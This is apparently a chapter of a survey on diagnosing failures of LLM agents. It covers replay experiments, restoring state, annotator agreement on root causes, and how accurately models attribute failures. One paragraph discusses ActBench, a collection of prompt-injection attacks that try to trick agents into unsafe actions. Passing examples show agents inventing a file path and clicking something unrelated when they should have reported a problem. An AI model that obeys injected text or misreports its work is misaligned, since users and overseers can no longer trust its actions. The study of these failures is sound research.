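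An experimenter could in principle test each condition on METR's list, for example by giving the same model only solvable tasks or launching the agents one at a time. But METR could not query the research model. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could no longer access it either.

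## How can a suspected cause be tested by running the system again?

METR could not experiment on the Hugging Face agents, but most developers can still run the agent that failed. They can return it to an earlier step, change whatever they suspect caused the failure, and let it continue. This kind of replay serves the same purpose for agents as the simulations that engineers ran after the 2003 blackout.

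### What a log leaves out

A log can show that an agent made an error and that the run later failed, but not how the run would have ended without the error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore argue that reading a finished transcript cannot reveal whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it.

Comparing many logs is of limited help because errors are also common in successful runs. *MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) used a language model to search 1,828 runs of multi-agent systems for errors that had not decided the outcome by themselves. The model found at least one such error in 75.2% of the failed runs and 54.3% of the successful ones.

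Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied how malicious text reaches agents, using ActBench, a collection of runs that includes attempts to trick agents into unsafe actions. The text came in a response from an online service in 84.9% of the successful attacks, but also in 84.6% of the tasks they could classify. The first figure therefore mostly reflects how ActBench was built, and is weak evidence that agents trust such responses too readily. After adjusting for the type of attack and of harmful behaviour, they could not tell whether service responses were more or less dangerous than local files.

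More careful reading also has limits. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) considers a tool call that failed either because of a timeout or because the agent supplied the wrong arguments. The two causes need different repairs but may leave similar records. Let λ be the probability, before anyone reads the record, that the cause was a timeout, and let β be the overlap between the records that the two causes tend to leave, from 0 if the record always reveals the cause to 1 if it never does. Anyone who relies on the record alone will choose the wrong repair with a probability of at least λ(1 − λ)β². If both causes are equally likely and β is 0.8, this minimum is 16%, however many times they reread the record. An experiment can reduce the error below this limit if its result depends on the cause.

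### The experiment

A replay experiment has five parts:

1. *Restore the state.* The analyst returns the agent and its surroundings to how they were at the suspected step.
2. *Change one thing.* This may be the agent's action, a tool's response, or an instruction from another agent.
3. *Continue.* The same agent acts from there to the end.
4. *Repeat.* Agents vary, so one success or failure proves little.
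5. *Compare.* The analyst also restarts the run from the same place with the original step left in, and compares the success rates.

The analyst can restore a state by loading a saved copy or by repeating the recorded steps. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeat the steps. Their program restarts the whole system and answers each request to the model or a tool with the recorded response. If a request differs from the recorded one, the replay stops.

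The comparison with an unchanged restart is important but easy to leave out. Without it, even the mistyped file name in the invented invoice run can look decisive. Correcting the misread total at step 4 does help, but its effect is only the increase in the success rate from 60% to 85%. An analyst would need about fifty restarts of each kind to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

### DoVer

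*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for "do-then-verify", turns this kind of experiment into an automatic debugger. It deals with teams of agents in which one, the orchestrator, makes plans and instructs the others.

A language model first divides the failed run into attempts. When a team of agents gets stuck, the orchestrator often makes a new plan, and each attempt lasts from one plan to the next. In one Who&When run, the agents tried to find a page by scrolling, then by using a calendar, and finally by working out the pattern of the web addresses. Each attempt can fail for its own reason, which is partly why Ma and colleagues disputed some of the benchmark's labels.

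For each attempt, the model names a suspected agent and step and gives a reason. It then turns this hypothesis into an edit to either the orchestrator's plan or an instruction to another agent. Three times, the program restores the state at that step, applies the edit, and lets the team continue.

The hypothesis counts as *validated* if at least two of the three reruns succeed. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the agents followed the edit and how many milestones of the task they reached. If they followed the edit in at least two reruns and got at least one important milestone further, the hypothesis is *partially validated*. If they followed the edit without getting that much further, the hypothesis is *refuted*. In all other cases, it is *inconclusive*.

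Ma and colleagues could not use the published Who&When logs because they do not contain enough information to restore the system's state. They ran the tasks again with GPT-4o and worked on the new failures. The first three rows of the table come from Magentic-One, a team of agents that can browse the web and read files. The last row comes from MathChat, a team that solves mathematical word problems.

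| Tasks | Failed runs | Attempts tested | Reruns that succeeded | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 26 | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 26 | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 26 | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 214 | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

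The paper summarises these results as repairing 18–28% of failures in one setting and 49% in the other, but these are percentages of tested attempts, and most of the Magentic-One runs contained several attempts. The model also produced no edit for 73 of the 214 failed GSMPlus runs. The tests validated or refuted between 29% and 59% of the hypotheses.

One hypothesis was refuted in a run about a train timetable. The model attributed the failure to the web agent not finding a data file, although the agent had already opened it. When the edit instructed the agent to open the file, it did so, and the run still failed. Another test, involving a research paper linked at the bottom of an article, was inconclusive. The web agent was instructed to jump to the bottom, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. Ma and colleagues then added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF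 files, after which DoVer could solve three cases that had been inconclusive. The failed experiments were useful because they exposed a missing tool, a standing condition that could not be fixed by editing an instruction.

Either verdict can be wrong. A refuted hypothesis may still be correct if the run contains a second error. In the altered invoice run, where both the amount and the client are wrong, correcting either one leaves a failed run, so DoVer's rule would refute two correct diagnoses. The rule may also validate a wrong hypothesis because the agents happened to succeed when rerun. If an analyst blamed the original invoice failure on the mistyped file name at step 2, there would be a 90% chance of at least two of three reruns succeeding, so the rule would probably validate the diagnosis even though that step had done no harm.

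Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that criticise the final answer and then try to improve it. Neither method rescued any of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When. But both act at the end of a run, so they don't show how often the team would have succeeded if restarted from the suspected step with nothing changed. The main results don't include such a restart.

### How often an unchanged restart succeeds

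Huang and colleagues ran this control on seven combinations of agents and tasks, with 50 failed runs in each. They restarted the runs at errors that the language model had flagged, sometimes leaving the error in and sometimes correcting it. The table gives the share of failures rescued in five of the seven combinations.

| Agents and tasks | Error left in | Error corrected | Difference in points (95% interval) |
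|---|---|---|---|
| MathChat, MMLU | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 (28.6 to 53.8) |
| MathChat, OlympiadBench | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 (7.9 to 38.4) |
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 (−3.0 to 17.7) |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 (−2.9 to 12.8) |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 (−11.0 to 2.5) |

The GSMPlus row covers the same framework and problems as DoVer's 49% result, and 42.1% of the failed runs in that row succeeded when restarted unchanged. Much of DoVer's best result could therefore be luck, though the comparison is only suggestive because the underlying models were probably different. Luck seems a weaker explanation for DoVer's results on GAIA, because very few failed Magentic-One runs succeeded when restarted unchanged.

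The large gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, is odd because Huang and colleagues had chosen errors that supposedly did not decide the outcome. The language model may have been wrong about which errors mattered. The corrections may also have contained part of the answer, since Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them and is a stronger model than those in the agents. Restarting the run without changes can't show whether this happened.

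Other researchers have found that luck plays a similarly large role. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), 16% of 55 failed runs succeeded when retried from a restored state without any repair, and the paper credits a repair only with its improvement over that rate. Sending arithmetic to a calculator, the obvious repair for the most common error, did not do significantly better than retrying. Luck also affects successful runs. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 of them three times each, 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

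A rerun may succeed even though the cause of the original failure remains. One of Luan's tasks asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The agents failed because they could not extract the weather records from the web pages. In a complete rerun they still had no records, but they correctly guessed 30% from general weather patterns.

### Other ways to intervene

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) test every step of a failed run rather than starting with a suspected cause. For each step, their program gets three small corrections from a language model and works out what would follow from each. A step counts as responsible if any of its corrections leads to success. The program repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (43%) in mathematics, programming and web research.

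That figure is probably too high. One success in three tries is enough, so luck can raise the figure, as it can under the definition in *HPFA*. On the web tasks, a language model predicted the result of each correction, and nobody ran the agent again. People checked 30 of these corrections on each of the two web benchmarks and judged 91% and 86% to be sound. The model that wrote the corrections had also seen the right answer, though it was told not to use it. When the model was not shown the answer, the result on one web benchmark fell by 21 percentage points.

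*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) picks a suspected step, replays the run with a repair designed for that diagnosis, and revises the diagnosis according to whether the outcome changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp explain that the repair is a message inserted into the recorded conversation. Almost any message might help by prompting the agent to reconsider, so Lin and colleagues also test a placebo message and a repair at the wrong step. If the placebo rescued as many runs as the repair, the repair's success would not be evidence for the diagnosis.

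This is a stricter control than an unchanged restart, but the repaired runs used a temperature of 0 and the controls used 0.2. Temperature sets how much chance enters a model's choice of words, so the two groups differed in randomness as well as in the message.

AgenTracer (2025) uses interventions to produce training data. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) reports that AgenTracer's developers planted faults in runs, replayed runs with changes, and trained a small model on the results to locate errors. Planting a fault is useful because its location is known. But the paper on Who&When Pro, a later benchmark, objects that AgenTracer regenerates the whole run, so the steps before the fault may also change and cause a separate failure. The paper gives no figure for how often this happens.

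These methods mostly test whether a step was necessary for a failure by changing the step and checking whether the failure disappears. Wang and colleagues' *VERSE* also roughly tests sufficiency by rerunning selections of the recorded steps and keeping the few that still produce the same error. This cut the median failed run from 129 steps to 8, making it much easier for a person to read.

The same approach works on a single model's written reasoning. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar, Nanda and Conmy repeatedly regenerate a model's reasoning from a chosen sentence onwards to measure how much that sentence affects the result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that there is no environment to restore in this case, which removes one of the main difficulties of replaying an agent.

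### Restoring the right state

A restored run needs more than the agent's conversation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp include the state of the environment, such as files and databases, and the state of the running program, such as open files and its position in any stream of random numbers. The history that the agent sees is separate. To test whether something in that history caused the agent's behaviour, the experimenter keeps the rest fixed and changes only the history. They list four kinds of change:

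- *Healed history.* The experimenter corrects the errors in the record or substitutes a flawless one.
- *Provenance swap.* The words stay the same, but they appear to come from somebody else. In one experiment, models openly corrected a wrong claim far more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared as their own thought. The rates rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.
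- *Placebo history.* The experimenter substitutes harmless or idealised content of the same length. In a repeated game, replacing most of the history with invented records of cooperation raised one model's rate of cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%.
- *Counterfactual injection.* The experimenter inserts an error, an outdated value or a summary where there was none.

Changing only the agent's history can create situations that would never arise in practice. Suppose an experimenter restores the invoice run after step 6 and edits the history so that the agent appears to have sent the net total. The client still has the wrong invoice, so the history no longer matches what the client received. To measure the full effect of the misreading, the experimenter has to restart at step 4 and let both the history and the world develop from there.

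Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tested whether identical saved states lead to identical runs. They used a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, and replaced the model with a fixed rule so the agent's choices could not vary by chance. They restored 24 saved states and compared each continuation with the live run. The saved data matched exactly, but 9 of the 24 continuations differed when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 differed when tools failed 20% of the time.

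The mismatch came from the random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. A computer generates such numbers in a fixed sequence from a starting value. The researchers had saved the state without saving the live run's position in that sequence, so the restored copies read from a different place. Once they saved and restored the position, all 24 states agreed with the live run. Rebuilding a state by repeating the recorded steps also worked every time.

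Two natural checks, comparing copies of the same state and comparing final scores, would have missed the problem. The five copies always agreed because they all started from the same wrong position. The final scores also agreed because the fixed rule retried failed calls until they worked.

Such differences matter if an analyst wants to know what would have happened in one particular run, which requires the same random events. To compare success rates over many restarts, the analyst only needs restored runs with the same chances of success as the original.

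An error in the restored environment is more dangerous because it can change those chances. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored a database in AppWorld, a simulated world of apps, by copying its files, but the program kept using a version it held in memory. No error message appeared, and they noticed only because they had built in a check that the restored data matched.

DoVer, REFLECT and Shah's Causal Agent Replay all run real interventions, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measurement in any of them of how often restored runs agree with the original runs. They want every claim about why an agent failed to include this measurement as standard. The demand is reasonable, although they have not yet run a full experiment of this kind with a model themselves.

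### What cannot be repeated

Many agents use a model on another company's servers, and such a model may give different answers to identical requests. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent several requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, and none of the four answers they could compare matched the original, though that is a tiny sample. On a server they controlled, all 34 matched. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers either. In one of Luan's cases, three replays at that temperature had identical earlier steps but produced three different wrong answers.

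Replay made failures easier to reproduce. A complete rerun led to the same failure 68.0% of the time, and a replay from just before the failure did so 80.8% of the time. Most of these replays preserved only two or three recorded steps. Where they preserved nine or more, the advantage over a complete rerun was about 26 percentage points. The outside world can also change between a run and its replay. In one replay, the program had sent Wikipedia too many requests, so Wikipedia rejected one that it had answered in the original run.

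Actions that can't be undone, such as sending an invoice, limit replay more severely. Simulated tools prevent a replay from sending real invoices, but the result is then only as reliable as the simulation. Replay may show that an earlier correction would have prevented the failure, but it doesn't correct the invoice the client already received.

### Does finding the cause improve the repair?

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, tested this directly on tasks such as refunds and configuration changes. Of their 96 runs, 72 contained one planted mistake, such as selecting the wrong order. The agent could later correct the final state, but each change left a permanent record, so a run passed only if it ended in the correct state and avoided unsafe operations along the way. Each row of the table adds one kind of help to those in the row above.

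| Help given | Passed | Correct at the end | Safe throughout | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 8.0 |
| Repair after a failed run | 50.0% | 99.0% | 50.0% | 16.1 |
| Detection during the run | 85.4% | 97.9% | 87.5% | 12.5 |
| Location of the first causal step | 87.5% | 100.0% | 87.5% | 11.2 |

The program located the exact step in all 72 faulty runs, but this led to only two more runs passing, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.50). It also shortened the average run by 1.24 steps. Most of the improvement came from detecting mistakes early enough to prevent harm.

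The experiment left almost no room for improvement over detection alone, so its result does not show that locating the cause is useless. With detection alone, 14 of the 96 runs still failed. In 12 of those, the system had already done something unsafe that no diagnosis could undo. Locating the cause rescued the other two, but even perfect diagnosis could not have rescued enough runs to produce a significant result.

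A second experiment also found little benefit. Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes*, improve agents by studying failed runs and rewriting the instructions of the part where each failure began. Tracing the error backwards changed which part they blamed in 12 of 25 failures. But when they left out the tracing, the success rate on new tasks fell only from 56% to 54%. It fell to 46% when they left out the selection of a small, varied set of failures to learn from.

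Luan's experiment is more encouraging. Restarting once at a step with visible symptoms, with advice suited to those symptoms, repaired 20.2% of 536 failed runs. Restarting once at a random step repaired 3.7%, and up to three complete reruns repaired 6.9%. But the random restarts didn't include tailored advice, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing the right step. Luan and colleagues also note that a symptom can guide a repair without identifying a unique root cause.

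Locating the error probably helps more in some tasks than in others. In Bonagiri's programming tasks, a method that criticised and rewrote its whole answer repaired 80% of its failures, compared with 41% for CausalFlow. In medical web research, the same method repaired 4%, compared with 44% for CausalFlow, although CausalFlow had some help there from seeing the right answers. A short program is easy to rewrite from scratch, but a long search contains a lot of correct work that a complete rewrite may throw away.

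A developer can also test a repair without being sure of the cause. Wang and colleagues did this in *VERSE* with a program that rewrites a coding agent's instructions and tools, and also revises its own methods. When the program could try out its draft changes before submitting them, the agent solved 41.1% of new tasks. Without such trials it solved 31.8%, compared with 34.0% before any changes. Each result comes from a single run of the whole procedure, so some of the difference may be luck.

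## Do people agree on the root cause of the same failure?

Developers need a suspected cause before they can test it by replay, and most benchmarks of failed runs use root causes chosen by people who read the records. If two careful readers choose different steps, a method can match one reader's answer and still be wrong according to the other's.

Many later papers rely on the labels in Who&When. To make them, Zhang, Yin and colleagues divided the 184 failed runs equally among three experts on AI agents. Each expert read their share and, for each run, named the responsible agent and step, gave a reason, and noted any doubt. They discussed the doubtful labels until all three agreed, rather than taking a majority vote. Each expert then checked another's labels for consistency. The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. The work was slow partly because, when an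 agent had searched the web, the expert had to visit the same sites to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels, depending on the person. Ma and colleagues, who built DoVer, report that the experts initially disagreed about 20% of the time, but that figure covers only votes on the doubtful labels. Nobody knows how often they would have agreed on the other labels, because only one expert labelled each run from scratch and the expert who checked it could see the existing answer. The written guideline also allowed for some subjectivity, as long as the experts could give reasons.

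### Second opinions on the same runs

Ma and colleagues relabelled 29 of the 30 runs in which Magentic-One, a team of agents, had failed on questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. They left out the other run because its question was ambiguous. They judged the published label uncertain in 14 of the 29 runs, some of them for more than one reason:

- In nine runs, the agents had made several attempts with different plans, and each attempt could contain its own decisive error.
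- In five, the trouble lay between two agents, so it was unclear which of them to blame.
- In seven, Ma and colleagues could find no clear error at the labelled step.

In one run with several attempts, a file-handling agent did not follow an instruction to unzip a file at step 24. The team changed its plan, and at step 51 it ran faulty code that produced the wrong answer. Who&When attributes the failure to step 51, but correcting step 24 might also have prevented it. In another run, the orchestrator told the web agent to pick a year using a control that did not exist. The web agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem, so both agents were at fault.

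The run that Barke and colleagues relabelled from step 3 to step 33 is probably also among the 29. Ma and colleagues agreed that step 3 contained no obvious error, but were unsure whether to blame the orchestrator for asking for a paper that nobody had downloaded, or the file agent for inventing a path to it. Barke and colleagues thought the agents had downloaded the paper to a different folder. Whether the paper was downloaded is a question of fact that anyone with access to the original disk could have settled.

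A new reading of a run can also differ from the original label because it uses a different definition of root cause. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the AI model Claude looked for the step where each error originated, and in 37 of 88 Who&When runs it chose an earlier step than the human label. The paper rightly doesn't count these differences as mistakes in the labels.

The same paper found a more serious gap by searching the text of all 184 runs. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Who&When blames an agent other than the orchestrator in most of these runs. The crash may not have been the root cause, because some teams had already been stuck for a long time. But the experts had to name an agent in every case, so even if they had agreed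 perfectly, they could not have blamed the surrounding software.

### What kappa measures

Two people sometimes agree by luck. The usual measure of agreement, *Cohen's kappa*, corrects for this. Let pₒ be the share of cases on which they agree, and pₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

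Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score a lot. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of agents that diagnose faults in online services, two reviewers accepted or rejected 500 diagrams of how a fault had spread. They gave the same verdict on 97.4% of the diagrams. But one reviewer accepted 96.8% of them and the other 96.6%, so random verdicts at those rates would have matched 93.6% of the time (0.968 × 0.966 + 0.032 × 0.034). Kappa is therefore only (0.974 − 0.936) / (1 − 0.936), or 0.59.

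Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters much less when people choose one step from a long run, because they would rarely pick the same step by chance. Its drawback here is that it counts labels one step apart as disagreeing just as much as labels a hundred steps apart.

Kappa also doesn't measure agreement about where a run went wrong unless people were labelling steps. Barke and colleagues report a mean kappa of 0.89 from three people who independently labelled 30 runs. In their introduction, they say this figure covers both the critical step and the category of failure. But they present the calculation in their section on the nine categories and conclude from it that the categories are well defined, so it probably measures agreement about the kind of mistake the agent made. Even if it also covers steps, the annotators had few to choose from in some runs, because the median run from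 one of the three sources has only three steps.

Zhao and colleagues report kappas from 0.78 to 0.94 for the two people who reviewed each failed run. This range covers several kinds of label, including the position of the decisive error. Both reviewers started from the same draft, written by Claude Opus 4.6. If both left a plausible draft unchanged, they would agree even if it was wrong.

*TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) gives the clearest figure for agreement on the step where a failure began. Two experienced programmers independently looked for the earliest decisive error in 102 failed runs of coding agents, and their agreement on the step had a kappa of 0.78.

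### Do detailed rules produce agreement?

The annotation rules may explain these high figures. Barke and colleagues wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each category. To label a mistake as an invalid tool call, for example, the annotator must confirm that the tool explicitly rejected the request as malformed and that a lost connection was not the main problem. *TrajAudit* counts a step as an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, not while it is still exploring several possibilities.

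A little direct evidence suggests that shared definitions help people agree. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), two people classified language models' wrong answers. In the first round, they agreed on the outcome category for 71.4% of 21 cases from one test. After discussing the definitions, they agreed on 88.2% of the outcome categories and 83.3% of the failure patterns. But these were short classification tasks that didn't require anyone to find a step in a long run.

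LongRCA Bench is a strong counterexample. Zhang, Feng and colleagues had detailed rules about inherited errors, repairs and verifiers, and 22 graduate students practised on 100 runs before the main work began. In the main work, more than one student labelled 294 of the runs, which gave 310 pairs of labels:

| How the two labels compared | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same responsible role | 66.1% |
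| Same step | 40.3% |
| Steps no more than five apart | 50.3% |
| Steps more than 20 apart | 38.1% |

The median length in this benchmark is 145 steps, so two people choosing a step at random would agree less than 1% of the time. The kappa for the step would therefore be about 0.40, roughly half the figure in *TrajAudit*.

The difference could have several causes besides the rules. The runs in LongRCA Bench are about three times as long on average, and they come from five fields instead of one. Wang, Xie and Huo also filtered their runs. They started with 500 and removed those with ambiguous tasks or with tests for requirements that the task did not mention, which left 364. They then kept only the 102 in which exactly one test failed, because several failing tests may point to several separate mistakes. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark with one answer per run, but it removes many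 of the runs on which people would probably disagree. Measuring the effect of the rules would require giving the same runs to two similar groups, only one of which had the rules.

Even if rules produce agreement, they may not identify the cause. If annotators always blamed the last step, their kappa would be 1, but in the invented invoice run they would blame the false report at step 8, which made no difference to the outcome. Under a better rule, such as choosing the earliest unrepaired decisive error, every annotator would choose step 4, but their agreement would not show that the misreading there mattered more than the skipped ledger check at step 5.

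An experiment can test whether the labelled steps mattered, which kappa doesn't measure. Wang, Xie and Huo took a random sample of 30 labelled runs and had the annotators correct the labelled step without looking at the reference solution. They then let the agent continue, and it succeeded in all 30. Restarting the runs from the same step without the correction would show how much of this was luck, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, so the labels evidently mark steps that mattered. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the result does not prove that the labelled step was the only cause. In the invoice run, the agent would succeed 85% of the time after a correction to step 4, 90% after a correction to step 5 and 100% after a correction to step 6.

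Some benchmarks can't report agreement between people. In Liang and colleagues' benchmark for search agents, one person labelled each run after a language model suggested where the errors might be. *ReCast* relied mainly on three language models, which all chose the same step in 766 of 1,496 failed runs. Two of the three agreed in another 346, and people decided the remaining 384. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people, because models trained on similar text may share biases.

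### Annotators without guidance

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents MP-Bench, a benchmark of 289 runs from the same kinds of agent teams and the same sources of questions as Who&When. After interviews and a trial task, the researchers hired three freelancers with five to more than ten years' experience in AI. Each spent about 115 hours going through every run step by step. To avoid steering the annotators, the researchers gave them no guidance on what a good strategy would look like. For each faulty step, the annotator wrote down the reason and what the agent should have done instead.

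Of the steps that at least one annotator marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by just one. Disagreement between pairs of annotators reached about 60%.

Analysts disagree about the root cause because they have different ideas of a correct run, according to In and colleagues. In their main example, one analyst expects the agents to start by searching the web, while another thinks it is acceptable to start by writing code. When the agents start with code, the first analyst blames that step and the second blames a later one. Neither has misread the record, and the task doesn't specify which approach to take.

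The example is convincing, but the percentages are weaker evidence. The annotators had to mark every incorrect action, including repetitions of the same mistake, and were not asked for a root cause. Two people could disagree about dozens of minor errors and still agree on the one that caused the run to fail. Some of the disagreement may also come from oversight. If three people each overlooked half of the wrong steps at random, all three would mark only 14.3% of the steps that anyone marked (0.125 / 0.875), which is close to the observed 16.2%. Asking the annotators to review the steps that only their colleagues had marked would help separate oversights from differences of opinion.

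### Knowing how the run ended

People who label a failed run know that it failed, and this knowledge affects their judgement. *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) demonstrated this effect, now called *hindsight bias*. In the first experiment, students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been, given the facts in the account. One group did not learn how the war ended. Fischhoff gave each of the other four groups a different outcome as the true one.

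Groups of students read the same account of a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. One group was not told the outcome, and the others were each given an ending, which in most cases was false. Each of these groups rated its ending as more likely than the uninformed group did. Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 34% on average, while those who believed it had happened gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21% and 38%. Being given an ending also changed which facts the students considered relevant.

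In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked students who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not, or as they thought other students who did not know it would. They still overestimated how predictable the outcome had been. Telling annotators to ignore the ending is therefore unlikely to fully remove this bias.

Hindsight can make an agent's error look more avoidable than it was. After the misreading at step 4 of the invoice run, the agent still had a 60% chance of success. A reviewer who knows that the client received the wrong amount will probably overestimate how great and how obvious the danger was. In the git run, the silence after step 2 seems like a warning only to someone who has already read the error message at step 23.

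Hindsight may also increase agreement. Annotators who know how a run ended can all overrate the same early step's role in the failure, which raises kappa but makes the labels worse. The students who labelled LongRCA Bench saw the official verdict on each run, and the MP-Bench annotators either received the correct answer or worked it out themselves.

Annotators need to know the outcome to identify a decisive error, since by definition correcting it would have changed the outcome. But they could first judge whether a step was wrong given the evidence available at the time. They would read the record only up to that step, with successful runs mixed in so that they could not assume failure. They could also estimate the agent's chances of success, and these estimates could be compared with the results of repeated restarts, like those Shen and colleagues ran. This would take far more time than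 reading each failed run once, so it may be practical only for a sample.

### Noise, or several valid answers?

Most people who build benchmarks treat disagreement as noise and try to remove it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues did so through discussion. Zhang, Feng and colleagues had two experts review the conflicting labels, and excluded 60 of 1,200 runs because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or inadequate support. This approach is right for disputes about facts, such as whether the team had downloaded the paper. It also suits cases where one annotator looked for the earliest error and another for the most serious one. Resolving disagreement also gives a benchmark an answer to score against and a developer a place to start debugging.

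In and colleagues think that several answers can be valid, so they keep every marked step and the reasons for marking it. Ma and colleagues also doubt that a failure always has a single responsible step, because they found that different changes could each make the same failed run succeed. They prefer testing a proposed cause to debating which step to label.

Keeping the reasons is a good idea, but In and colleagues also rank steps by how many annotators marked them and recommend fixing the steps with the most votes first. This favours obvious errors over harmful ones. In the invoice run, more annotators would probably notice the harmless file name at step 2 than the misread total at step 4.

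Three analysts could agree on every fact in the invoice run and still each choose a different step (4, 5 or 6) as the root cause, because they were using different criteria. Further discussion might lead them to choose the same step, but it would not correct a mistake, because none of them had made one. In such cases, a label is more useful if the analyst records the criterion with it.

If people agree on the facts and the criterion but still disagree about the root cause, the run may have no single turning point, like many of those that Rahman and colleagues studied. A benchmark that excludes runs its annotators can't agree on will probably contain fewer of these gradual failures than developers meet in practice.

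## How accurately do language models identify the root cause?

Labelling a failed run takes a person 20 to 30 minutes, so developers want language models to do it. Most benchmarks count a model's answer as correct only if it names the exact step people labelled.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues, who introduced Who&When in 2025, tried three procedures that later papers still use for comparison:

- *All at once.* The model reads the whole log in a single prompt and names the responsible agent and step.
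- *Step by step.* The model reads the log from the beginning and stops at the first step it judges to be the error.
- *Binary search.* The model decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

In the invented invoice run, the step-by-step procedure might stop at the mistyped file name in step 2, because the model has not yet read the steps where the agent recovers. Binary search needs only about eight decisions for a run of 145 steps, but the model cannot undo a wrong one. If each decision were right 80% of the time, all eight would be right in 17% of runs.

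The best scores in their paper were 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step. Newer models do much better. The table gives step accuracy on the two parts of Who&When, which are short runs by automatically designed teams (9 steps on average) and longer runs by Magentic-One (29 steps). The first four rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and the rest come from *ReCast*.

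| Model or method | Short runs | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| CHIEF, using DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.8% | 24.1% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| Random guess | 16.4% | 5.8% |

CHIEF has a language model draw a causal graph of the log and trace the error back through it. ReCast is a small trained network that reads the internal activations of another model, Qwen3.5-27B, as it processes the log. The ranking at the top of the table is weak evidence of which model is better, because the percentages from Zheng's group imply that they tested only 28 of the longer runs, and Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on those by a single run.

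General models have also caught up with some specialised ones. *AgenTracer* reports that its small trained model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%. That model's scores of 37.3% and 20.7% are now below those of all four models at the top of the table.

### Longer runs

LongRCA Bench is much harder. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, five existing methods found the labelled step in 30.4% to 36.4% of Who&When runs, but in only 2.8% to 13.2% of LongRCA's 1,140 runs, whose median length is 145 steps. The best of the five, ECHO, organises the log at several levels of detail and puts the answer to a vote. Zhang, Feng and colleagues reached 24.1% with a method of their own:

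1. The model summarises the log one segment at a time and lists steps that may have contributed to the failure.
2. The program combines the summaries into an outline and retrieves the original text of the most promising steps.
3. Where the log contains instructions between agents, the program adds the nearest relevant instruction that came before each of those steps.
4. The model decides whether the error was already in the instruction or first appeared when the recipient acted on it, and names the root step and the responsible role.
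5. The program checks that the answer is valid and that the instructions it cites exist.

It is unclear which components of this method help. When Zhang's group removed the main ones one at a time on a sample of 200 runs, step accuracy fell by 1.5 to 6 points, but none of the drops was statistically significant.

On the same sample, accuracy depended more on the method than on the model. The new method's accuracy was 27.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. With four of the five models tested, the new method beat the best older method by 10 to 14 percentage points.

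The method named the responsible role correctly in 51.1% of all runs. That is only 10.8 percentage points better than always naming the role most often responsible in each of the benchmark's five sources, which would have been right 40.3% of the time.

### Checking the run against rules

A model reading a long log can easily miss a contradiction that a simple check would catch. The tool that Barke and colleagues built, AgentRx, therefore writes checks for each run and passes the results to the model that names the step:

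1. The tool converts the log to a standard format.
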